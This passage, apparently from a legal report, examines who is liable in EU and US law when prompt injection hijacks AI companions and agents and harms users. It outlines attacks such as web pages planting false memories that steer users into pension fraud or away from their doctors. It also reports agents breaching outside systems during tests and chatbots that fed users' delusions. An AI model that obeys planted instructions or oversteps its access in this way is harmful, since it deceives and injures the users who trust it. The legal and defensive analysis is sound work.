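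The delay matters to victims because a person generally can't rely directly on an EU directive against a private company. If the teacher lives in a country with no new law, its courts must interpret the old law in line with the PLD as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it. She might eventually have a claim against the state for failing to act. The European Commission can also take legal action against countries that miss the deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that the Commission usually begins by sending a letter of formal notice and allowing two months for a reply, as it did in September over several other directives.

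The PLD generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules, but national laws will still differ when all 27 are finished. Finland is keeping its long-standing exclusion of the state-of-the-art defence, as the Directive permits, while Germany is keeping the defence for everything except genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden also plan to use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption. Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows this and expects that courts may have to decide.

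### The dispute over separate AI liability rules

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the PLD. It covered claims under national fault-based law, where a victim must show that somebody did something wrong. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a company's fault caused its AI system's output. The directive could also have helped victims recover pure economic loss where national law compensates it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

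It would have given the teacher only limited help. Courts would have presumed that the company's fault caused the AI system's output, but she would still have had to show that the output caused her loss, which is the hardest part of her case. Its rules on disclosing evidence would have applied only to high-risk AI systems, and most companions are not high-risk.

The idea came up again in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents reportedly got into outside organisations' systems during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament disagreed and saw gaps that left people and businesses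 without full protection when large companies' experiments caused harm. One of them, Axel Voss, belongs to the centre-right group that mostly opposes new rules.

The dispute reached the full Parliament on 22 October. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the development and testing of AI. She argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and needs less regulation.

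Kokalari's argument is a reasonable case for waiting before adding more safety rules, but it isn't a reply to a complaint about compensation, because the AI Act provides for fines and gives victims no right to damages. Van Sparrentak's comparison is also weaker than she intended, because the PLD will treat software much as it treats chargers. The maker of a faulty charger doesn't have to pay for pure economic loss either.

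Her point about testing is stronger. Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it hadn't placed the product on the market or put it into service, so an agent that escapes from a test might harm people before the PLD applies. For people like the teacher, though, the main gap is compensation for lost money, which reviving the 2022 proposal would leave to national law.

### Collective actions

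The CRA creates no right to damages. Prighter's *Recital 31*, a copy of part of the CRA's preamble, explains that the PLD deals with compensation and that a manufacturer may be liable under it for failing to supply security updates. But the CRA also amended the EU's directive on representative actions. From December 2027, approved organisations such as consumer associations will be able to sue on behalf of consumers over breaches of the CRA that harm them collectively.

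The association could ask a court to order the vendor of a companion app to stop letting web pages change the app's memory. It could also seek compensation, but only if another law, such as the PLD or national contract law, entitled the users to it. Claims under the PLD don't have to wait for the CRA, because recital 29 preserves the existing routes for representative actions.

In the pension fraud, one web page planted the same false memory in 40 users' companions. A collective action could establish for all of them that the app was defective. This would spare each user the cost of experts and a dispute over disclosure, making claims of a few thousand euros realistic to pursue. Each user would still have to prove that the companion had changed their mind and that they had become ill. Users who had lost their savings but had not become ill would have no claim under the PLD, even in a collective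 action.

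## Liability for hacked devices and chatbots in the United States

No American court appears to have decided a claim by someone manipulated by a hijacked chatbot. The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive, so such a claim would depend mainly on state law, which varies. The nearest precedents are lawsuits by car and camera owners against makers over weak security, and lawsuits by families against chatbot companies over what a chatbot told someone. The owners have usually not won compensation. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let one of the families' suits go ahead.

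### Why owners of insecure devices have lost

Federal courts hear a claim only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury or is about to. They have dismissed suits for lack of this requirement, known as standing, when owners sued before anyone had hacked their devices. In the Ninth Circuit's *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), drivers complained that hackers could get into their cars' computers, but they knew of no car hacked outside a controlled test. They also said they had paid too much for insecure cars. The court wanted facts to support this, such as a recall or a fall in resale prices, and noted that nearly all cars on the market had wireless technology that could be vulnerable. The decision isn't binding precedent, but another federal appeals court reached a similar result five years later.

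The owners in the later case had better evidence of danger, because security researchers had hacked a Jeep in 2015 while a *Wired* journalist was driving it. According to Justia's summary of *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), the maker immediately recalled the affected vehicles and provided a free software update, and nobody successfully hacked another one. Four people sued on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased a 2013–2015 Chrysler vehicle with the same entertainment system. They claimed to have overpaid but produced no evidence when the company challenged that claim, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* observes that the prompt repair helped the company.

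A man who falls ill because a hacked AI companion told him to stop seeing his doctor has clearly suffered an injury. But a user who only learns that her companion is vulnerable to prompt injection is in much the same position as the Toyota drivers. Every agent built on today's models has the same weakness, so she would struggle to show that hers was worth less than a competitor's. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are more lenient than the federal courts.

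Even a real loss may not be recoverable in negligence or product liability, because the economic loss rule generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. In the leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on oil tankers damaged only themselves. The companies that had chartered the ships wanted their repair costs and lost income, but the US Supreme Court held that they couldn't recover these from the turbines' maker outside contract. The case arose under maritime law, but most states have some version of the rule.

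The vendor of a hacked device or chatbot can also argue that the hacker's crime was an intervening cause, meaning a later act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued companies that had allegedly made the fertiliser used in the 1993 bombing, arguing that they could have made it harder to turn into explosives. The Third Circuit held that the bombers' crime was an intervening cause.

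### When a foreseeable crime leaves the maker liable

A crime doesn't always break that link. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American common law that courts often follow, a crime doesn't excuse the defendant if its likelihood is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. A hotel that gives a guest a room with a broken lock can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

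Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to hacking in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Criminals had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 employees from a medical centre's computers and used some of it to file false tax returns. The court held that the employer had a duty to protect data it had required its staff to provide, and that the criminals' involvement didn't remove that duty. It also held that the economic loss rule didn't stop the employees from suing for their financial losses, because the duty existed independently of any contract. Courts in other states have been less willing to set that rule aside.

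In *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* (2017), the lawyer Alan Butler argued that makers of connected devices should be liable for the damage hackers do with insecure devices, because hacking is foreseeable and the maker is well placed to prevent it. The argument is persuasive when hackers get in through a default password. But such liability would have helped fewer of the Mirai botnet's victims than one might expect, because a website that goes offline mostly loses business, and product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

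Rebecca Crootof's *The Internet of Torts* (2019) is mainly about companies that harm customers by interfering with their devices remotely, for example by switching them off. She argues that a company that stays connected to a product keeps power over it after the sale, and that courts should recognise corresponding duties. This reasoning applies well to AI companions because the vendor supplies every reply and decides what can enter the companion's memory, whereas a thermostat's maker may send only an occasional update.

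Negligence law requires a vendor to take only reasonable precautions, which limits its exposure if a single hidden sentence leads to thousands of claims for a crime it didn't commit. Strict product liability gives a careful vendor less protection, although many states judge a product's design partly by whether a safer design was feasible.

### Strangers speaking through Ring cameras

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, sells doorbells and home security cameras. Customers routinely put its indoor cameras in bedrooms and used them as baby monitors. The cameras had a speaker as well as a microphone, so whoever controlled the account could talk to people in the room.

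Attackers broke into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020, according to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. They used methods nearly as crude as Mirai's, trying usernames and passwords stolen from other websites or guessing passwords by the thousand. In at least 910 accounts they took further actions, such as watching live or stored video, and in at least 20 cases they kept their access for more than a month.

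Many of the hackers also spoke to their victims. Women lying in bed heard strangers swear at them, and children heard racist abuse. A hacker sexually propositioned and threatened an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility. Another threatened to harm a family unless it paid a ransom in Bitcoin. One child became so afraid of her bedroom that she needed therapy. The Norwegian testers had demonstrated the same danger with the Cayla doll, but that attack required the intruder to be near the house.

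Ring had plenty of warning from several such attacks in 2017 and 2018 and from four reports in which security researchers described the weakness. One researcher guessed his own password after 1,000 tries without Ring noticing. Ring employees later wrote that the company had allowed thousands of login requests a second from one internet address, when about six a day would have been appropriate. Ring introduced a second login check in May 2019 but did little to encourage customers to use it, and fewer than 2% did that year.

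The FTC alleged that Ring had deceived customers by presenting its cameras as a secure way to monitor their homes, and that its weak security was an unfair practice. It also objected to Ring letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. The unfairness charge on security concerned access to live feeds and recordings, not the camera's speaker. But the FTC used the harassment to support the deception charge, arguing that a camera that lets a hacker threaten a family creates the risk it was sold to reduce.

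In a 2023 settlement with the FTC, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds, adopt a security programme that included stronger login checks, and report future break-ins to the agency. Ring denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems before the FTC began its inquiry. The FTC later sent out more than $5.6 million in 117,044 payments, or about $48 each. The refunds depended on Ring's agreement because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the provision the FTC relied on doesn't allow courts to order them.

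The FTC had brought a similar case against the camera maker TRENDnet in 2013, after a hacker posted links to live feeds from nearly 700 of its cameras. In the FTC's case against the router and camera maker D-Link, a judge dismissed the unfairness claim in 2017 because it alleged only a risk of harm. D-Link still agreed to a security programme in 2019.

The FTC's power isn't limited to devices. If a vendor advertised a companion app as safe to confide in but ignored a known way of planting false memories in it, the FTC could bring much the same charges. To prove unfairness, it would have to show substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Users would struggle to avoid an attack contained in text they can't see.

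### How the private suits against Ring ended

The plaintiffs in *In Re: Ring LLC Privacy Litigation* (2021) included buyers, twelve children and an elderly woman in a nursing home. In June 2021 the US District Court for the Central District of California sent buyers who had set up accounts in Ring's app or on its website to private arbitration, because they had accepted terms of service that required it. The children and the elderly woman hadn't accepted the terms, and the judge held that their guardians' acceptance didn't bind them.

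Ring appealed. Law Street Media's *Ring Wins Stay Pending Arbitration in Cyberattack Suit* reports Ring's argument that people who live with a Ring device "use" it as they would an air conditioner or a water heater, whoever bought it. Ring also asked the judge to use the Communications Decency Act to dismiss the remaining claims, arguing that third-party hackers had caused the injuries, according to Mealey's (2021). It is unclear how the appeal and that request ended.

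By September 2023, only five named claimants remained, and they asked the court to approve a settlement that would change Ring's practices but not compensate its customers (Mealey's, *Proposed Settlement Of Ring Privacy Lawsuit Provides Only Injunctive Relief*, 2023). Kroll describes one term as a future opportunity to opt out of information sharing. The final judgment, *In re Ring LLC Privacy Litigation* (2024), awarded the five claimants $5,000 each for representing the others, and their lawyers $475,000 in fees and costs.

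The settlement covered people who had bought a Ring device or created an account, which would not include a child who only slept in the room. No court appears to have decided whether Ring owed damages to anyone a stranger had threatened through a camera. The Ring hacks are the best American example of hijacked devices being used against the people who trusted them, and they led to a regulator's settlement but no precedent on compensation.

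### What device statutes require

California's SB 327, in force since January 2020, requires makers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features suited to what the device does and the information it handles. If people can log into a device from outside the home network, it is normally enough to give each device a unique password or make the user create a new login before first use. A maker could therefore have met the password rule while letting customers reuse a stolen password, as many Ring customers probably did.

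The statute defines a connected device as a physical object. It doesn't hold manufacturers responsible for unaffiliated apps that users add, and only government lawyers such as the state's attorney general can enforce it. Oregon's 2019 law has similar requirements but covers only devices used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Violating it is an unlawful trade practice.

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary federal label for wireless consumer devices that meet security standards. The Federal Communications Commission adopted the rules in 2024. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025, before the label was established in shops. The label would cover an app or cloud service that a device needs for its main features, but not an app sold without a device. An AI companion app or website is outside all three schemes.

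### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

In chatbot cases, courts have made more progress on whether software can be a product. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots that play fictional or real people, and he became deeply attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

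In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The court dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including product liability and negligence.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and that product liability doesn't cover words and ideas. The second point has good authority in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book wasn't a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

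The judge held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She cited a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the driver's app for being distracting. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not about any idea it conveyed. Garcia complained about the sexual content of her son's conversations, but she also complained about the app's design, saying that it didn't check ages, gave its chatbots human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content.

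This distinction is useful but hard to apply. Checking a user's age is plainly a design feature. A chatbot's mannerisms are also a design choice, but they reach the user only as words.

On negligence, the judge rejected the argument that Character Technologies had a duty because it controlled the chatbot. She relied instead on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harming others, and can control it, must reduce the risk or make sure that sufficient precautions protect people from it. That rule could help the victim of a hijacking, because it doesn't require the vendor to eliminate the risk.

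The case never reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed it in January after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or show good reason to reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several other suits. The ruling remains an early decision by one trial judge, which other courts may follow or ignore.

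Rulings in 2026 appear to have added little on these questions. In April, a federal judge in California refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a parallel case in state court wouldn't resolve all of the claims. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* also describes a dispute over the two lawsuits, not over whether ChatGPT is a product. Google raised that issue in May in another suicide case, arguing that product liability claims don't suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

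### The free speech defence

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction and can defeat claims for damages. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. The judge let the company rely on its users' rights, but said that at that stage she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech."

The judge drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media. When a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. If the company instead asks a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that any human has chosen to express a view. The judge thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second example.

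*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* also favours protecting chatbot output as speech. It predicts that if courts agree, most injury claims will fail unless the chatbot's words meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

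The First Amendment defence should be weaker when an attacker has hijacked the chatbot. The amendment doesn't protect fraud, and a rule against letting web pages alter a companion's memory doesn't suppress any opinion. A vendor could reply that the attacker's message may be lawful, such as a sincere but foolish belief about diets, and that fear of liability would make vendors block a lot of harmless text. That concern is reasonable when a claim is based on the message itself, but less so when the claim is that a stranger could control the companion without its user's knowledge.

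### Section 230 and who wrote the words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a social network usually isn't liable for a user's defamatory post. Companies have also used it against claims about design, with mixed results.

In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former boyfriend impersonated him on a dating app and sent strangers to his home and workplace. The man sued over the app's lack of safeguards, but the Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred those claims. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents alleged that a feature displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar their claim because it concerned Snap's own design rather than anything a user had posted.

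Recent claimants have followed the approach that worked against Snap. According to a National Law Review article, a Section 230 defence is highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies, because claimants increasingly target specific design features. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports a tentative ruling that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok from the state's claims about addictive features. That case concerned social media, though, and another National Law Review article lists Section 230 among the issues courts may still have to resolve in chatbot cases.

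An ordinary chatbot composes its own replies, so its vendor can't easily defend itself by arguing that they are somebody else's information. That defence is more plausible when the chatbot has been hijacked, because an outsider supplied the instruction. It would be strongest if the agent merely repeated the attacker's hidden text, and much weaker if a language model turned one planted sentence into three weeks of personal persuasion.

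The more the victim emphasises that an attacker was behind the words, the more she helps the vendor argue both Section 230 and intervening crime. If she emphasises that the model composed them, the vendor can reply that she is suing over ideas. Her best approach is to focus on how the attacker got in, for example through a memory that any web page could change.

### A claim over a hijacked companion

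Suppose the man whose companion talked him out of seeing his doctor lived in Florida. His illness gives him standing and avoids the economic loss rule. Following *Garcia*, he would argue that the companion is a product with a design defect because it treated a stranger's text on a diet website as an instruction. The vendor would compare him to the readers of the mushroom encyclopedia. He could answer that, unlike the companion, a book can't be changed by a stranger's instructions after it is sold.

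He would then need the reasoning from the device and data cases to show that the attacker's crime does not relieve the vendor of liability. Prompt injection is well known, and an outsider taking control of the agent is the hazard that security measures are meant to prevent, so section 449 should apply if the vendor neglected a reasonable precaution. His case is stronger than the Port Authority's because the vendor still controlled the companion when the attacker used it.

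A pending case may show how courts treat a third party's crime in claims over chatbots. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, replying to a suit over the shooting, said it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company. A ruling for OpenAI wouldn't necessarily defeat the man's claim, because the gunman used the chatbot himself and didn't need to exploit a security weakness.

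The man would still have to prove that, without the companion's advice, he would have kept seeing his doctor. His medical records might help if he had kept every appointment until the week he shared the web page.

The retired teacher who sent her savings to a fraudster would have a much harder case. The economic loss rule would probably defeat a product liability claim for the money. Florida has confined that rule to product liability since 2013, so a negligence claim might do better, but she would have to persuade a court that the vendor's duty extended to her finances. She might not recover for her depression either, because Florida courts generally require a physical impact before they compensate emotional distress caused by negligence. The EU directive, by contrast, covers medically recognised psychological harm.

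### California's new chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws here that apply to AI companions without a physical device. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots and simple voice assistants on smart speakers.

Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

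SB 243 gives people a right to sue, which SB 327 does not. Someone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But SB 243 has no general security requirement. If a hijacker made a companion chatbot encourage self-harm, the victim could argue that the operator's procedure for preventing such content was inadequate, but if the hijacker used the chatbot to promote a fraudulent pension fund, the operator might have complied with every duty under the law.

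AB 316, which took effect on the same day, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A vendor therefore can't avoid liability by saying that the model chose its own way of persuading the victim. But the vendor can still use its most natural defense, blaming the hijacker, because the law preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

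### Does tort law need new rules for agents?

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs only a few specific changes to handle AI agents. He says that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that courts have dealt with similar difficulties before, as in medical malpractice cases where nobody may know whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that victims would usually not have to prove carelessness.

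The medical comparison is helpful for a hijacked companion chatbot. Some states allow damages for a patient's lost chance of survival, even if the patient would probably have died anyway. A court could in principle take a similar approach to someone who might have made the same decision without the chatbot, and award part of the loss. This would be a substantial extension, because most courts have limited the idea to medical cases. The training data proposal would help less, because prompt injection can succeed against a model trained on good data.

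Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, see more serious gaps. They compare an AI agent with a human agent acting for someone else, such as an employee. An employer may be liable for carelessly hiring or supervising an employee, and Gabison and Xian suggest that someone who delegates work to an AI agent could face similar claims. But an AI agent can't consent to the relationship, and its behaviour may change when someone rewords a request or adds distracting or hostile text. Users may be unable to find or fix such faults, which is an argument for making the provider strictly liable. Providers may resist because they can't predict how customers will use the agent.

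The comparison with employees is also weaker in practice when someone hijacks the agent. An employer can question a bookkeeper who suddenly recommends a strange investment, and may notice that she seems nervous or has a new car. A hijacked companion chatbot shows no such signs, and the only person talking to it may be the one it is deceiving.

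## How responsibility divides among vendor, deployer and attacker

If a hijacked AI companion harms its user and the attacker cannot be held to account, the user has to seek redress from the vendor, the model supplier and the deployer. Their duties depend on what each controls. A company can acquire a manufacturer's duties, which are the heaviest, without writing any code.

### How a company becomes the manufacturer

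Under both the CRA and the PLD, a company is the manufacturer if it has a product developed and sells it under its own name. A firm that assembles a companion from a rented model, a bought speech recogniser and some free code is therefore the manufacturer of the whole companion. Article 13 of the CRA requires the firm to check that other people's components, including free ones, don't weaken the companion's security. If the firm finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains that component and deal with the problem in its own product.

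A company can be treated as a product's producer just because its name is on it. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), a coffee machine made in Romania by Saeco, a Philips subsidiary, caused a fire in Finland. The Court of Justice held that Philips counted as the producer under the 1985 directive because it had allowed its name to appear on the machine, even though the label also named Saeco. A furniture shop that puts its own brand on a vendor's assistant takes a similar risk under the PLD. The shop could argue that a logo in a chat window shows customers whose website they are on, not who made the software. But after the Philips case, it would be unwise to rely on small print naming the vendor.

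A company can also become the manufacturer by substantially changing somebody else's product and then supplying it. The PLD relies on product safety law to define which changes are substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and increases the risk. Choosing a tone of voice from the vendor's settings wouldn't qualify. A consultancy that turned a recipe assistant into a companion for bereaved people, with a memory and web access, probably would become the manufacturer. It could still avoid liability for a defect in a part of the assistant that its changes hadn't affected.

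An attacker who plants a false memory also changes the product but doesn't supply it commercially, so these rules don't make the attacker a manufacturer.

### When the AI Act moves duties to another company

Article 25 of the AI Act applies similar rules to high-risk systems. A deployer or distributor becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

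If the furniture shop also instructs its customer assistant to rank job applicants, the shop becomes the provider, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. It will then have to meet the Act's security requirements from December 2027. The vendor stops being the provider of that version but must still give the shop the information and technical access needed to comply, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the shop to meet the provider's duties without that help.

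The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and access they will give it. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

Article 25 doesn't affect most companions and shopping assistants, because they aren't high-risk. It is also harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software, because an agent's behaviour can shift as it accumulates memories. Nannini and colleagues find that the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification is unresolved, and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced.

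### Whom an injured user can sue

Under the PLD, the user's main possible defendant is the manufacturer of the companion. The manufacturer of a component, such as the model supplier, is also liable if its defective component made the companion defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

A downloaded American app may have neither. The user can then ask a distributor, such as a shop that resold the app, to name a responsible company in the EU or the distributor's own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace if its presentation would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or a trader it controls, was supplying the app.

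This list doesn't include deployers. A shop that merely runs a vendor's assistant may still be liable as a manufacturer because of its branding, or arguably as a distributor. Otherwise, the customer has to sue it under other laws.

If several companies are liable, the user can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others under national law. For example, the retired teacher could collect the €6,000 cost of treating her depression from the vendor, which might then claim €2,000 from the model supplier. She wouldn't have to join that dispute or wait for it to end.

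The vendor may find it hard to recover the €2,000 from the model's supplier. A component manufacturer isn't liable if the defect results from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received. If the vendor allowed any web page to write to the companion's memory, the supplier could reasonably blame that design. The vendor would have a better case if the supplier had advertised a model that could resist instructions in text labelled as untrusted, and the model had failed far more often than promised.

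A contract can also shift the cost between the two. The PLD specifically allows a very small software company's customer to waive its right to recover money from the company. This protects a two-person firm whose code ends up in a popular companion, but an injured user can still sue it directly.

### What a deployer controls

The deployer usually decides what the agent can read, what it can do and when a person has to approve its actions. If the agent processes personal data, the deployer is normally the data controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A vendor that runs the agent on the deployer's instructions is a processor. If the vendor also uses the agent's conversations to train its own model, it becomes a controller for that purpose. The vendor is normally the controller for a companion app that people download directly.

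The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller to choose a processor that can protect the data, and both must provide appropriate security. Its definition of a data breach includes the unlawful alteration of personal data. If an attacker plants a lie about a user's sister in a companion's memory, the controller may therefore have suffered a breach even if no data was stolen. The controller must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell the users if the risk is high. These duties also apply to companion websites that fall outside the CRA.

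The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, published guidance on AI agents on 18 February 2026. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a 71-page technical and legal framework, not an enforcement ruling. According to IAPP, the guidance lists prompt injection and inadequate human oversight among the risks. Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* explains that the controller must work out who is responsible for each part of the processing and document where the data goes. This is harder with an agent because it may call on other companies' services while it works. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) adds that a company putting an agent into an existing service will often have to reassess its compliance.

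Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* lists some of the safeguards, including separate compartments for an agent's memory, a hard limit on how many steps it can take, and a "rule of 2". Meta had proposed a rule with a similar name in 2025. Under the rule, an agent shouldn't combine all three of these without human oversight:

- input from untrusted sources
- access to sensitive data
- the power to act on its own

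A furniture shop's assistant would have all three if it read customer reviews, looked up order histories and issued refunds. The shop could have an employee approve each refund, or remove the assistant's access to either the reviews or the order histories. An attacker who hid an instruction in a review would then have much less to gain.

Like other limits on an agent's powers, the rule works less well against persuasion. A companion that can only talk, but reads web pages and remembers its user's secrets, arguably has just two of the three, so it could follow the rule without any human oversight. A regulator could partly fix this by treating a change to the companion's memory as an action that needs approval.

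In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority called OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" and urged users and companies to keep such agents off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). A company that ignored this advice and was then attacked would struggle to argue that its security was appropriate.

Hackers published data about millions of people that they had taken from Bulgaria's tax agency. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the breach alone didn't prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove it was appropriate. Placing the burden of proof there considerably helps the user of a hijacked agent, who can't see the deployer's security settings. If the deployer and the vendor share responsibility for the damage, the user can claim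 full compensation from either.

### Can a deployer blame its chatbot?

A deployer also has to take reasonable care over what its agent tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

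The case is useful because the passenger recovered a purely financial loss, which is often the hardest kind to recover. He succeeded because he was the airline's customer and had asked about its fares. However, the tribunal hears small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and nobody had hijacked the chatbot.

A customer who buys a bogus warranty because a shop's hijacked AI assistant recommended it could make much the same argument. The shop would reply that it had taken care and that an attacker had supplied the false information. A court would have to examine what permissions the shop gave the assistant, whether it had tested the assistant against hidden instructions, and what it did after the first complaint. If the shop let the assistant keep recommending the warranty for a week after a customer reported it, the shop would have little excuse.

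### When the deployer is a private person

Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer controls nearly everything a business deployer would, but has far fewer duties. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If somebody hijacks an agent that sorts its owner's email, the owner has no duty to notify a regulator.

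In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that the household exemption didn't cover a Swedish woman who had published details about her fellow church volunteers on a website. If a private person's agent posts publicly about neighbours, that person may become a data controller.

The owner may also owe ordinary duties of care to other people. For example, a hijacked agent might imitate its owner's writing style in an email to the owner's elderly father and persuade him to stop taking his medicine. The father might have a negligence claim against the owner if the owner had ignored clear warnings that the agent was sending strange messages. An owner who had noticed nothing and installed every update would be much harder to blame.

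When the owner is also the victim, there may be no one to sue. The volunteers who wrote the software normally have no liability under the PLD, and the owner can claim from a commercial model supplier only by showing that the model itself was defective. *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026) concludes that under current US law, probably nobody is liable when a prompt injection makes an agent send $500 in cryptocurrency. That conclusion fits free software on somebody's own computer much better than it fits commercial agents, because a vendor that ignored a known weakness could face a negligence claim or an action by the Federal Trade Commission.

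### Which crimes the attacker commits

If the attacker wants money, fraud is the easiest offence to apply. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine that responds without human intervention. A criminal who tells an AI companion that a fake pension fund is genuine can therefore commit fraud before the companion repeats the lie. In the United States, the federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money by deception over electronic networks, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in most cases.

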